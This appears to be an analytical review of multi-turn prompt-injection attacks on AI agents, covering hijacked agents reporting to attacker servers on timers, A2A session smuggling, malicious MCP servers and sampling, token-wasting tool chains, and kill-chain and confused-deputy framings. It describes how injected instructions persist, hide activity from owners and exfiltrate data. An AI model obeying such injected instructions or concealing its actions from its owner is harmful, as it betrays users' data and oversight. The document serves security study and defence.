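The server payload was the most successful of the three on MiniMax-M2.5 and the least successful on each of the other four models. On Kimi-K2.5 it succeeded about half as often as the payload that collected information. These results don't fit well with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the payload makes no difference and that success depends on the route. Perhaps some models are more likely to treat an order as suspicious when it tells them to obey an outside server than when it tells them to run a local command, but the study did not test that.

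The team restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 further trials, and the text stayed in the file in all 90. The agents carried out the payload after 78% to 90% of the restarts, depending on the route. When the team confined an agent's tools to an isolated container, success fell to zero because changes to the file disappeared along with the container.

The team confirmed that the server payload had worked by checking for a marker file, which showed that the agent had fetched a page and carried out one task. The test didn't include a second instruction that depended on the result of the first. The 57% therefore measures how often the channel opened and the infection spread, and a long operation through that channel could succeed much less often. The infected agent could also make up to three attempts at persuasion, of up to eight turns each. On Kimi-K2.5, the first attempt succeeded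 in 22% of trials, and retries raised this to 40%. None of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

The paper is inconsistent about which tool the server payload uses. It describes the payload as using the agent's page-fetching tool, which would keep the channel open even if the owner disabled the command line. But in the paper's tests of defences, the same payload used a command-line program, and restricting the command line stopped it.

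### Agents that report to the attacker on a timer

An instruction in memory has no effect until the user comes back, but a scheduled task can run without the user. OpenClaw has a built-in one called the heartbeat, which prompts the model every 30 minutes by default to work through a file of things to check.

In *Agent Commander*, published by Embrace The Red in March 2026, Rehberger used the heartbeat to make hijacked agents report to a server for new tasks. He took over an OpenClaw agent by sending it an email, which it read without any action by its owner. He also took over two similar agents, Kimi Claw through a document the user asked it to analyse and NanoClaw through a website. NanoClaw has no heartbeat, so the injected instruction created a scheduled task instead.

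Agent Commander sends goals in ordinary language instead of the exact commands that traditional control servers send, and the agent works out the steps. For example, Rehberger asked an OpenClaw agent to open an Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it to his server. An attacker can therefore use a computer without knowing how its owner has set it up. But because the agent chooses the steps, the outcome is less predictable, and Rehberger expects attackers to lose some control over what their agents do.

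The heartbeat also helped Rehberger hide the activity, because an agent can finish a heartbeat without notifying its owner. This worked "surprisingly well". Owners also often assign heartbeats to cheaper, weaker models, which are easier to deceive. Claude Opus 4.6 caught more of the attacks, but Rehberger eventually found prompts that worked on it reliably.

Compromised agents sometimes followed only part of their instructions, especially when these came from the first injected prompt. One OpenClaw agent detected the addition to its heartbeat file while summarising the day's notes. Another followed the heartbeat instructions for a while, then stopped entirely. Rehberger suggests that repetition makes malicious steps look normal to an agent, but this last case is a reason to doubt that it always does. He doesn't say how many agents he tested or how often each failure happened.

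Partial obedience is less of a problem for an attacker with a timer than for one in a single session, because the timer prompts another attempt even after a refusal. Suppose that an agent obeys only 10% of its heartbeats. At 48 heartbeats a day, and if each is independent of the others, the chance that it obeys at least once in a day is

$$1 - 0.9^{48} \approx 0.994$$

Frequent contact has a cost as well. If each heartbeat carries a 1% chance that the agent or its owner notices something, the chance of discovery within a day is

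$$1 - 0.99^{48} \approx 0.38$$

Both percentages are invented, but they illustrate why Rehberger expects compromised agents to make contact only occasionally in future, much as spies do. The independence assumption also favors the attacker, because the agent that stopped obeying would presumably have kept ignoring its instructions at later heartbeats.

OpenClaw's heartbeats may also influence one another for a technical reason. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) explains that they ran in the same session as the user's conversation, so material the agent read in the background could enter that conversation's context, and the agent might later save it to long-term memory. The experiments used the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw. A fix proposed in February would remove uneventful heartbeats from the session's record, but the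 study concludes that the wider risk remains as long as heartbeats and the user's conversation share a session.

Scheduled tasks can also protect a change to memory. In Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, a document with hidden instructions led the agent OpenClaw to connect itself to a chat account that the attacker controlled and could use to send new orders. The researchers, whose company specialises in agent security, used this access to change the file that describes the agent's personality. The Decoder reports that they then scheduled a task to overwrite the file every two minutes. An owner who noticed the change and corrected the file would also have had to find the task, or it would soon have overwritten the correction.

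The same company later found a way to put a scheduled agent inside a commercial service, OpenAI's Workspace Agents. The service let employees describe an assistant in ordinary language, connect it to their email and files, and schedule it. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* describes a link that made the service build such an agent to the attacker's specification, with access to the victim's accounts and permission to send email without asking. The victim had to click the link while signed in to ChatGPT, and have access to Workspace Agents and at least one connected service.

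From then on, the agent checked the victim's inbox every five minutes for emails from the attacker, carried out the task in each one and sent back the results. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2* reports that, in the researchers' tests, the agent mapped an organisation's staff and projects, found a confidential term sheet and employees' pay data, and searched Slack messages for passwords. It also used the victim's Teams account to send colleagues a link to a fake login page.

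The attacker here had written the agent's basic instructions, including one to obey those emails, so there was no need to trick an agent that was working for someone else. Everything the agent needed to keep running (the timer, the inbox and the permissions) was a normal part of the product, and closing the browser or starting a new chat would not have stopped it.

Because the results arrive by email, a person could read each report before writing the next task. But most of the published tasks are general requests, such as a search for anything important in the victim's files, that an attacker could have written before seeing any results. Zenity Labs does point out that the map of the organisation would help an attacker decide where to look next.

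Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, the fix removed the part of the link that had carried the attacker's instructions, and nobody had detected any abuse.

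## Can a connected tool or another agent steer the model in the same way?

The attacks described so far began with an instruction that reached the model without the user's knowledge, through a link, web page, email or altered file. An attacker whose server is already connected to the user's software can skip that step. The model contacts the server because the user asked for something the server offers, and the server's first reply can contain a follow-up prompt.

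Two protocols have made such connections common. MCP (Model Context Protocol), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for connecting models to tools and data. A chat program or code editor that supports it can connect to many MCP servers, each offering tools that the model can call, such as a file search or a currency converter. These servers can run on the user's computer or elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project counts close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. A2A (Agent2Agent) connects agents to each other, so that one company's agent can delegate a task to another company's agent. An MCP server is usually an ordinary program, while the other party in an A2A exchange is an agent, typically with its own language model.

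Users have few ways to judge an MCP server before they connect to it. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) put the number of public servers at more than 16,000 in August 2025. Volunteers and small developers had written most of them, and the sites that listed them had no robust auditing. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) surveyed 127 installation guides and found that 73% had readers run code straight from a GitHub address without checking its integrity. The US National Security Agency warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that a server can often change what it does after the user has approved it, without asking again.

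The attacker's text can reach the model even before the first tool call. To choose a tool, the model needs each tool's name, description and list of inputs, all of which the server's developer writes.

### An agent that asks clarifying questions

In late 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling. The target was an agent acting as a financial assistant, which could look up a customer's investments and buy shares. It delegated questions about the news to a research assistant that the attacker controlled.

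In the first test, the user asked for an investment portfolio and profile, and then for a briefing on the AI market. The financial assistant passed the second request to the research assistant, which replied with a clarifying question instead of a briefing. The financial assistant answered, and the research assistant asked another question. The financial assistant's log has seventeen entries between the original request and the finished briefing. By then the research assistant had obtained the chat history, the system instructions (the developer's standing directions to the model), the list of tools and the technical details for calling them.

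In that log, calls from the financial assistant alternate with responses from the research assistant, which is the pattern of a chain-request. The order of the user's requests also mattered, because the portfolio came first and was already in the session history when the questions began.

In the second test, the research assistant supplied the news but added "requirements" along the way, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. This attack works only if the attacker knows that the financial assistant has a tool for buying shares, which Unit 42 notes the first attack could reveal. Running the two tests in sequence would be a clear case of choosing an instruction based on earlier answers, but Unit 42 presents them as separate demonstrations.

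Unit 42 also writes that a hostile agent powered by a language model can base its instructions on the live conversation. The first test fits that description, though a fixed list of questions about history, instructions and tools could have produced the same result. Unit 42 gives no success rate for either test.

The financial assistant kept answering because an agent that receives a vague task is supposed to ask what the client wants, and the client answers to get the task done. Delegating the task therefore had the same effect as Reprompt's opening prompt. The user would probably have noticed nothing, because the questions were visible only in a developer's interface that displays every internal step, and an ordinary chat product tends to show just the final answer.

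The attack exploits the trust that developers build into agents that work together. Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself, and expects the attack to affect any protocol that lets two agents hold a conversation. The risk is lower where a single administrator controls all the agents. The researchers had not seen the attack in the wild. Their proposed safeguards include out-of-band confirmation of sensitive actions, signed agent identities, and checks that a conversation stays on its original task.

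### A server that borrows the user's model

In a normal MCP exchange, the user's application controls when the model runs and what it is shown. A feature called sampling lets a server request a run and supply the prompt. For example, a server that needs a document summarised can send a prompt to the application, which runs it on the user's model and returns the output. The server's developer then doesn't have to pay for a model.

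The server writes the whole prompt, including optional system instructions, and can label its own messages as the user's. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists this labeling among MCP's architectural vulnerabilities. The label may help an attacker less than the freedom to write the rest of the prompt, because labels had little effect in the experiments by Ye and colleagues.

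Unit 42 tested sampling by connecting a malicious server to a widely used coding assistant, which it chose not to name. The server offered a working tool for summarising code, but added hidden instructions to the prompts it sent to the model.

One hidden instruction was to write a fictional story after the summary. The model wrote about a thousand extra words at the user's expense, and the server received them. Unit 42 calls this resource theft. The user saw only the summary because this assistant condenses tool output before displaying it. Unit 42 cautions that other products may show the whole text.

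In the attack that Unit 42 calls conversation hijacking, the server used sampling to get the model to include an instruction in its output, which then became part of the user's conversation. When the user asked a follow-up question, the assistant answered like a pirate. Greshake and colleagues had used the same harmless payload in 2023. A server can do this more directly by putting an instruction in the result of a tool call, so the test is better evidence that a server's text can persist in a conversation than that sampling is especially dangerous.

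In the remaining attack, covert tool use, a hidden instruction made the model call a file-writing tool and save its output on the user's computer. The assistant mentioned the file in the middle of the summary, where few users would notice. The malicious server had supplied the tool, so it could have written the file without the model. Unit 42 considers it possible for such an instruction to make the model call another server's tool. That attack would matter more, because it would give the attacker an ability the malicious server lacked.

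In each of these tests the server sent a prepared prompt, and its next move did not depend on the answer. The feature does allow such dependence. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* describes a loop in which the server receives the model's output, runs any tools the model requested, adds the results, and sends a new request, as many times as it needs. The tool loop thus runs on the server, with the user's model doing the work. If $h_k$ is the message history that the server writes for its $k$-th request, and $y_k$ is the model's output, then

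$$y_k \sim M(h_k), \qquad h_{k+1} = S(y_1, y_2, \dots, y_k)$$

This gives an attacker more control than Reprompt did, because the server writes the entire history each time instead of only adding to it. If the model refuses, the server can reword the request and send it again with the refusal left out of the history.

By default, the model receives only what the server puts into the prompt. The server can ask the application to include material from the user's conversation, but the application may ignore the request, and the project is withdrawing the option. Sampling therefore makes it easier for an attacker to use a model for free than to obtain the user's secrets.

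The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, deprecates sampling. Existing software can keep using it for at least twelve months, but developers of new software should not adopt it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, the official Python development kit still implements it, with a warning. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a sampling request, and that applications let users inspect and edit the prompt before the model runs it. Because these are only recommendations, an application can comply with MCP and still run every request without showing it to anyone. Rate limits and limits on the length of tool loops are also recommendations.

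The reasons for retiring sampling were mostly practical. Few applications support it, it is difficult to implement properly, and a server that needs a model can call a provider directly. But the Model Context Protocol proposal also describes sampling as the most security-sensitive of the three features it retires, because it can allow prompt injection and data exfiltration. The low uptake limits how many people Unit 42's attacks could have reached.

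### A tool that always needs one more call

An attacker can run a chain through ordinary tool calls, without sampling. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered harmless MCP servers to waste the user's money while still completing the user's task. They edited only text that the model reads, including input descriptions and the server's replies, and left the tools' names, functions and final results unchanged.

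The altered description adds two inputs, a step number and a long filler text. When the model calls the tool, the server replies that the job is still running and requests another call with the next step number and the filler written out again. If the model abbreviates the filler, the server has it repeat the step. The server returns the real result only after the last step. An automated search refined the wording of these texts until models complied reliably.

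The server has only three kinds of reply, but each reply depends on what the model has just sent, so this is a chain-request even under a strict definition. The server also has an advantage over a hostile web page because it withholds the result the model needs to finish the user's task.

Earlier attacks of this type inflated a single output. Their cost could not exceed the maximum length of one output, $M$ tokens, whereas a chain of $n$ calls can cost up to $nM$. In these experiments $M$ was 16,384 and the budget was six calls, which gives a ceiling of

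$$6 \times 16{,}384 = 98{,}304$$

tokens for the calls. Across six models and two sets of test questions, the average query used between 57,255 and 90,298 tokens, or 58% to 92% of that ceiling. These are the results for ToolBench, the larger set, with 261 questions:

| Model | Tokens, original server | Tokens, altered server | Increase | Task success, original server | Chain ran and task succeeded |
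|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315× | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102× | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100× | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483× | 90.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333× | 86.6% | 78.9% |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66× | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The largest increase, 658-fold, came from Mistral Large on the other set of questions, where its average rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. These multiples depend heavily on each model's starting average. Seed-32B used the most tokens on both sets, but its multiples are among the smallest.

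Zhou and colleagues describe the success rate under attack as close to normal, which is true of Llama-3.3-70B. For the other models, however, the last column is 6 to 14 percentage points lower than the one before it. Some of the gap may come from runs in which the model got the right answer without following the chain, which count as failed attacks.

Energy use also rose by a factor of roughly 100 to 560, and an unrelated task on the same machine slowed to about half its normal speed.

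The team had the models check their own behaviour and had two safety classifiers, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, read the full record of each run, but each method flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. A filter for unnatural-looking text didn't help either. The classifiers look for harmful content, and filler contains none, so we can infer little from their results about a monitor that compares a tool's current cost with its usual cost. An exchange 483 times its normal length should stand out in such a comparison, which the team proposed as future work but did not test. Caps on tokens or tool calls limited the expense but didn't stop the attack, which tended to use up whatever the cap allowed.

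The experiments used a simulated agent, one tool per question, and placeholder data instead of live results. None of the requests were for sensitive information. A model that will write out meaningless filler six times might still refuse to send a customer's account details, so these success rates can't be applied to data theft.

### Servers whose parts support each other

Zhao and colleagues divide an MCP server into six components: its public description, its configuration, its start-up code, its tools, the data it supplies, and the ready-made prompts it offers to users. A malicious developer can abuse each of them, and the components can reinforce one another. In one example, a server combines an authoritative-looking description with distorted data and a false tool result. If a model checks the result against the data, the two may agree because the same attacker wrote both.

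The team argued that this reinforcement occurs but did not measure it. It tested one malicious server at a time, starting a new conversation for each trial, and ran 15 trials for each pairing of model and application. Manipulated tool output succeeded in every trial across ten pairings. A trial counted as a success if the model passed the malicious content on to the user, which is a less demanding standard than carrying out an order.

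Misleading tool descriptions succeeded in 89% of trials on average, but they never worked on GPT-4o in the code editor Cursor. In a simpler application called fast-agent, they worked on GPT-4o every time until the researchers added a copy of Cursor's system instructions, which cut the success rate to 6.7%. The same instructions did not protect three other models, against which the attack succeeded in Cursor at least 93% of the time. All five models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

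Zhao and colleagues then generated 120 malicious servers and ran two security scanners on them. One scanner detected four. The other, which used a language model to read the code, was good at finding malicious programs but caught only two of the ten servers that manipulated their tool output.

Some servers would pass inspection at installation because they only become malicious later. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) models a server that returns correct results for a set number of steps and then starts returning malicious ones. The NSA describes a similar demonstration, in which researchers connected a second, malicious server to an application that was using a WhatsApp tool. The malicious server presented a harmless instruction at installation, replaced it with a malicious one after its second use, and got the application to expose the user's messages.

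### Does a stateless server rule out a long attack?

A server that changes its behaviour after its second use has to keep count of its uses, which complicates a distinction Unit 42 draws between MCP and A2A. Unit 42 says that MCP servers are generally stateless, meaning they keep no history from one tool call to the next, and that they tend to run fixed code without a model. It concludes that they are poorly suited to attacks that develop over several turns, and that session smuggling exploits A2A "in ways that are not possible in MCP".

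Nothing in MCP prevents a server from storing every request it receives. Ordinary servers probably don't, because a currency converter, for example, has no reason to remember the last conversion, but an attacker writes a server for a different purpose.

MCP was not stateless when Unit 42 made the comparison. Under the November 2025 version, a server reached over the web could issue a session identifier that the application had to include in every later request. The July 2026 version removed these sessions so that any copy of a server could answer any request, which makes large services easier to run. The change was not intended as a security measure. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate explains that a server can still carry information from one call to the next by giving the model an identifier, such as an online shop's number for a shopping basket, to include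 in its next call.

Two of the attacks already described used the same device. Reprompt's addresses contained a stage number, and the servers in the cost experiments had the model supply a step number. In the general form of a chain-request, the server's reply depends on everything it has received, $S(d_1, \dots, d_t)$. If the latest request repeats whatever matters from the earlier ones, a server with no memory can choose the same reply from that request alone:

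$$s_t = S(d_t)$$

The model's context window then serves as the memory. The servers in the cost experiments come close to this, because they need to store at most one value to check that the step number rises by one each time.

The new version of MCP is stateless, but it also gives servers a standard way to hold an exchange of many turns and keep its state without passing that state through the model. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* specifies that a server may answer a call by asking for more input, such as the user's confirmation before it deletes files. The server can attach a string that records the progress of the exchange, which the application must return unchanged and must not try to interpret. The server may keep asking until it has the input it needs, and during the deprecation period it can also send sampling requests this way.

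Under one of the new rules, a server may send a request only while it is handling a call from the application. Earlier versions only recommended this. The rule prevents a server from interrupting the user unprompted, but it does not affect a chain-request, because there the server only replies.

A server can also influence the model after its own part in the conversation ends. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes replies whose hidden instructions stay in the context window and affect how the model uses tools from other, trusted servers. Over several interactions, these instructions could gradually shift the agent's goals without the malicious server needing any memory.

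The point about fixed code is no stronger, because any server can call a language model over the internet. MCP's developers now advise servers that need a model to call one directly instead of using sampling. As long as sampling still works, an attacker could also have the victim's own model write the next question, and the victim would pay for it. Neither Unit 42 nor Zhou and colleagues tried this.

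Unit 42's distinction between agents and tools partly holds. Agents routinely ask each other questions in plain language, whereas an MCP tool has declared inputs, so a currency converter that requests the chat history looks out of place. A better pretext would make such a request less conspicuous. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant-booking tool that requests health information, supposedly to prevent allergic reactions.

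The cost experiments show that an MCP server can run a multi-turn attack that responds to the model. But that attack only got the model to produce filler, while the hostile agent in Unit 42's A2A test obtained a customer's financial history by asking for it. No one has tested whether an MCP server could question a model as freely as that agent did.

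## In what sense does the model become part of the attack chain?

In a chain-request attack, the attacker's server only receives web requests and answers them with text. Searching the mailbox and summarizing a private conversation happen on the victim's side, where the language model chooses the actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model is the target of the attack, but it can also reasonably be called part of the attack chain.

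### The argument, premise by premise

1. The attacker's server cannot reach the victim's data or tools. In Reprompt, the server had no password for the victim's Microsoft account and no connection to it.
2. The model can reach them, because it runs with the user's permissions. Copilot opened in a session where the victim had already signed in.
3. The model turns each instruction into actions and sends back the result. The Reprompt server asked for a summary of the last conversation, and Copilot found the conversation, wrote the summary and put it into a web address.
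4. Without the model, the attack stops. The server can only answer requests, and those requests come from the model.

If all four are true, the model does a job in the attack that nothing else there does.

The claim that the server lacks access has exceptions. A malicious MCP server receives whatever the user passes to its tool, and the servers in Zhou and colleagues' cost experiments were built only to use up the user's computing budget, so they needed no data. The attack's dependence on the model is weak evidence that the model is part of the attack chain, since the attack also depends on the victim's internet connection. The argument therefore depends mostly on how much work the model does between receiving an instruction and sending the result.

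How much the model contributes to the attack varies. Copilot had to do almost nothing to supply a user's name, but when the server requested everything Copilot had learned about the user, Copilot had to select what to include. Rehberger's Agent Commander left even more to the model because it sent goals instead of exact commands.

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) describes this work as a kind of compiling, which translates a programmer's text into something a machine can run. Requests to show a customer's details, pull up the active account or export the customer's database row can all lead an agent to make the same tool call. The attacker doesn't have to know the tool's exact name or input format, because the model supplies both. Brodt and colleagues add that an injected prompt may reach an application the attacker has never seen. The prompt can then instruct the model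 to work out which files, tools and memory stores are available, and what to do next.

### The confused deputy

"Confused deputy" is an older computer security term for a program that misuses its permissions on someone else's behalf. In a confused deputy attack, a less privileged attacker typically gets a privileged component to make a request that the attacker could not make directly, as David C explains in the post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Suppose that a backup program may read every file on a shared computer, and an ordinary user tells it to copy the payroll file into a folder that the user can open. The user can then read the payroll, even though the program only did what it was built to do.

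The model is in the same position in a chain-request. The server has no access to the mailbox, so it gets the contents by asking the model, which does. McHugh calls this capability abuse and distinguishes it from alignment bypass, in which an attacker gets a model to do something that its developers trained it to refuse. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025, was mainly capability abuse because it took data that Copilot could already read. An assistant that routinely summarises email has no general reason to refuse a request to summarise another message.

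David C uses the confused deputy in place of the more popular comparison with SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Developers fix this with parameterised queries, which send the query and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as an instruction. Language models have no equivalent, and David C considers the comparison dangerous because it encourages developers to expect one.

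A classical confused deputy can also be fixed. The backup program could check whether the user is allowed to read the payroll file before copying it. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers can reduce the risk but perhaps never remove it. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he argues, it may be a poor use of a language model. McHugh agrees that the SQL comparison is a bad guide to defence, but still uses it to describe the parts of an attack.

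The NCSC position is persuasive about models but less conclusive about whole systems. Pant and colleagues' proof supports the same conclusion about models but doesn't cover designs in which a separate program decides whether to allow each tool call. David C recommends such safeguards and cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, Copilot would have lost access to the victim's data in Reprompt as soon as the server's first reply arrived, and the later questions would have produced nothing. The user's name would still have leaked unless Microsoft had also treated a prompt inside a link as text from an outside party.

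### The promptware kill chain

In January 2026 Brodt and colleagues proposed a scheme that places the model's role within a longer operation. They call the malicious prompts promptware, since a set of such prompts behaves like malware when a model carries it out. Their kill chain adapts a model that the defence company Lockheed Martin published for conventional cyberattacks. It has seven stages, and an attack may skip some of them. The table shows how the paper classifies the two attacks that matter most here:

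| Stage | What happens | ZombAI (ChatGPT, 2024) | Reprompt (Copilot, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context window | Web page | Prompt in a link |
| Privilege escalation | The attack overcomes safety training or another control | Overrides earlier instructions | Bypasses a control |
| Reconnaissance | The model discloses what data and tools it has | None | None |
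| Persistence | The instructions outlast a single response | ChatGPT's memory | The session |
| Command and control | The model fetches new instructions | From GitHub | From the attacker's server |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | None | None |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | Data theft | Continuous data theft |

Reconnaissance normally comes before a break-in, but Brodt and colleagues place it afterwards because the attacker learns about the system by questioning a model that is already following the attacker's instructions. They find it in only one of their cases, a 2024 research demonstration. Reprompt's server did little except ask questions, but it doesn't qualify because they define reconnaissance as finding out how to proceed, and Reprompt's published questions were a fixed list that no answer could change.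 A server that adapted its questions to the model's answers would qualify.

The paper applies the scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. It counts 17 with some form of persistence, meaning that instructions stayed in the AI system. Only two, ZombAI and Reprompt, had command and control through prompts, which let the attacker send new instructions.

### When the model only opens the door

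In several other attacks on the list, the attacker controlled the machine remotely, but not through the model. In one, called ZombAIs, a web page got Anthropic's computer-using agent to run the attacker's code, and in another, a website did the same to Devin, a programming agent. The code then connected the machine to the attacker through conventional malware such as Sliver, a ready-made remote-control program. From then on, the attacker sent commands to the malware and would have kept control of the machine even if the owner had switched off the agent. Brodt and colleagues conclude that the model served only to gain access.

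Rubrik's ChatMate falls between these cases and Reprompt. The break-in relied on running code, as with Devin, but the operator then used the resulting channel to send prompts to Copilot.

### When malware uses an AI service as a relay

The roles can also be reversed, so that an AI service passes on the orders and ordinary malware carries them out. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing access, which received its orders through OpenAI's Assistants API. The company's incident responders found it in July 2025 while investigating intruders who had been inside a network for several months, apparently for espionage.

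That service let developers create and store custom assistants on OpenAI's servers. The intruders used it to exchange messages with their malware. The malware looked up the list of assistants in an account and checked a description field to see whether to wait or collect a command. It fetched the encrypted command, ran it on the infected machine and posted the encrypted result as a message. It then created a new assistant whose description marked the result as ready.

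This was multi-turn command and control, much like a chain-request, but it did not involve a language model. Microsoft reports that the backdoor used none of the service's features for running models, and a review with OpenAI found that the account had made only limited calls to the service. The attacker could have used a shared document instead. OpenAI disabled the account and its key, and had already scheduled the Assistants API's retirement for August 2026.

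Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) demonstrated a relay in which a model did run. Malware on an already infected computer used the public websites of Grok and Copilot to exchange data and commands with the researchers' server, and the existing safeguards did not prevent it. The assistants needed no account, so there was no key to disable. The model fetched a page and extracted the command, but it had no access to the victim's files. The malware had that access, gathered the data and carried out the command.

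| Role of the AI system | Example | What carries out the orders | If the AI system goes offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | ZombAIs, Devin | Malware on the machine | The attacker keeps control |
| Executor | ZombAI, Reprompt | The model, with the user's permissions | The attack stops |
| Relay with a model | Check Point Research's demonstration | Malware on the machine | The malware needs another channel |
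| Relay without a model | SesameOp | Malware on the machine | The malware needs another channel |

All four premises hold only for the executor. The phrase "AI used for command and control" is therefore ambiguous, and a count of such cases means little unless it separates these roles. The roles may also merge in future. Check Point Research expects malware to use models to choose which machines to pursue and which files to steal, but describes such uses so far as limited and largely experimental.

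### Does the kill chain hold up?

Brodt and colleagues write that command and control is feasible only once an attack has achieved persistence, which is hard to reconcile with Reprompt. They describe persistence both as letting instructions "survive beyond a single inference", meaning one run of the model, and as keeping a foothold across sessions. Reprompt's instructions outlasted a single response but ended with the session, so it had command and control without persistence in the second sense. It did have persistence in the first sense, but so does any two-turn exchange, because text stays in the context window, and a requirement that weak rules nothing out.

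The requirement may be left over from an earlier version of the paper, which had five stages and treated command and control as the most advanced form of persistence. A more accurate requirement would be that the attacker's instructions remain active for as long as the control lasts. Control lasted for one session in Reprompt and until someone cleared the memory in ZombAI.

The paper also finds no persistence or command and control in 2023, but Greshake and colleagues demonstrated both that year on a test application. Their study is the earliest entry on the list, which includes their attacks on Bing Chat and plugins but not the one on the test application. That application never contacted a real server, which could justify leaving it out, but the paper says it covers studies as well as incidents. ZombieAgent also arguably belongs in the count, since it received orders by email, which amounts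 to command and control, but the list doesn't count it. Counting both cases would raise the total from two to four of 36. The list also ends before Agent Commander, Brainworm and AgentForger, so "only two" describes the record up to January 2026.

These choices affect the paper's main historical claim, that attacks have come to cover more stages over time. The abstract gives 21 attacks with four or more stages, the introduction 15 and the summary table 22. Adding up the stages of each attack on the list confirms 22, with none of the three attacks from 2023, seven of the twelve from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 to January 2026. The introduction's 15 may therefore be the figure for the latest period. The share rose modestly from 58% in 2024 to 71% in the latest period, but the samples are small and were selected by the researchers. The larger rise, from 2023 to 2024, depends on only three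 attacks from 2023. If Greshake and colleagues' tests counted, the earliest study on the list would have five stages, the highest number for any attack.

Privilege escalation is another stage that may inflate the totals. The paper equates it with jailbreaking and says an attack doesn't need it when the model would do what is asked anyway, but its list marks the stage for 33 of the 36 attacks. The EchoLeak entry refers to retrieved material being automatically mixed into the context window, which isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense. McHugh keeps the term privilege escalation but records capability abuse and alignment bypass separately. That distinction is more useful for a chain-request, because better refusal training addresses alignment bypass more directly than it addresses the misuse of ordinary permissions.

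The kill chain is still a useful vocabulary because it distinguishes between getting into the context window, staying there, and receiving new instructions, while "prompt injection" covers all three. The totals for each stage are weak evidence, since they depend on how the researchers classified a few dozen demonstrations.

### Is this only repeated prompt injection?

Every follow-up prompt is an injected instruction, so in one sense a chain-request is prompt injection several times over. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, provide the best support for this view. Their taxonomy PIAtlas, published in October 2026, sorts injected text by how its author built it. Its six classes correspond to what the author can change while the request stays the same:

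- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how legible it is to a filter
- the reason it gives for complying
- the situation or role it sets up
- the form of response it demands

The taxonomy labels each turn of a longer attack separately. It deliberately leaves out how the text arrives, what the attacker wants and how the turns relate to each other, so it does not cover command and control. Damianakis and Psounis regard injections through MCP servers, memory and other agents as familiar constructions in new channels. Reprompt's question about the user's city would presumably count as a plain command, the taxonomy's simplest technique.

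The researchers compared PIAtlas, which has six classes, with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. None required a seventh class, which suggests that follow-up prompts need no new kind of wording. But 709 of those categories matched no class because they described something other than how a prompt is constructed. The researchers also examined 13 publicly disclosed attacks and found that the decisive trick was often in the delivery. This evidence supports the objection as far as wording goes, but looking only at wording leaves out much about an attack, including how it is delivered.

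The prompts in a chain-request depend on one another, and their wording alone doesn't show how. A list of separate injections omits what the attacker learned from one to the next. McHugh's scheme captures more of this dependence, since an analyst can record the attacker's goals in order and classify an instruction to fetch new orders as part of the payload. That works for a fixed script like Reprompt's, but if the server adapts as it goes, the analyst can't determine its later goals from the opening prompt.

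The objection is right about prevention. A defence that stopped every injected instruction would also stop every chain-request, and nobody would need a separate theory. The distinction matters because existing defences stop only some injected instructions.

### Is a browser running a hostile script any different?

A hostile script in a web page can also act with the user's permissions. It runs inside the browser, where the user may be signed in to a bank, and it can send data to a server and receive new code in return. The server can reach the account only through the browser, and the attack ends if the browser closes. By the argument's own standard, the browser is a working component of the attack too, so being a component doesn't make language models unique.

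A browser executes a script literally, so the attacker has to write code that fits the page, and a change in the page's layout can break that code. An attacker can instead give a model a goal and leave it to work out the steps. A script could have answered Reprompt's question about the time of day by reading the clock, but it would be difficult to write a short script that picks out the important parts of a private conversation.

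A model gives an attacker more flexibility than a browser does, but it is also less dependable. A browser runs the same script the same way every time, while some of Rehberger's hijacked agents followed only part of their instructions or stopped altogether.

Browsers and models also differ in how well they can be defended. David C names cross-site scripting, the usual way of getting a hostile script into a trusted page, alongside SQL injection as a problem that developers can solve by keeping data and instructions apart. Browsers still suffer such attacks when developers make mistakes, but there is a correct way to build the page. No equally complete fix exists for a model that reads untrusted text and holds the user's permissions.

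### Does "part of the attack" imply intent?

The model is part of the attack chain because it performs a function in the attack, as the backup program did in the theft of the payroll file. This doesn't imply that the model meant to take part, as saying that a person took part in a burglary usually would. Brodt and colleagues attribute the intent to whoever supplies the input, which they define as promptware when it comes "with the intent of exploiting the LLM". The word "deputy" also avoids implying that the model meant to take part, because a confused deputy is still trying to serve the person who appointed it.

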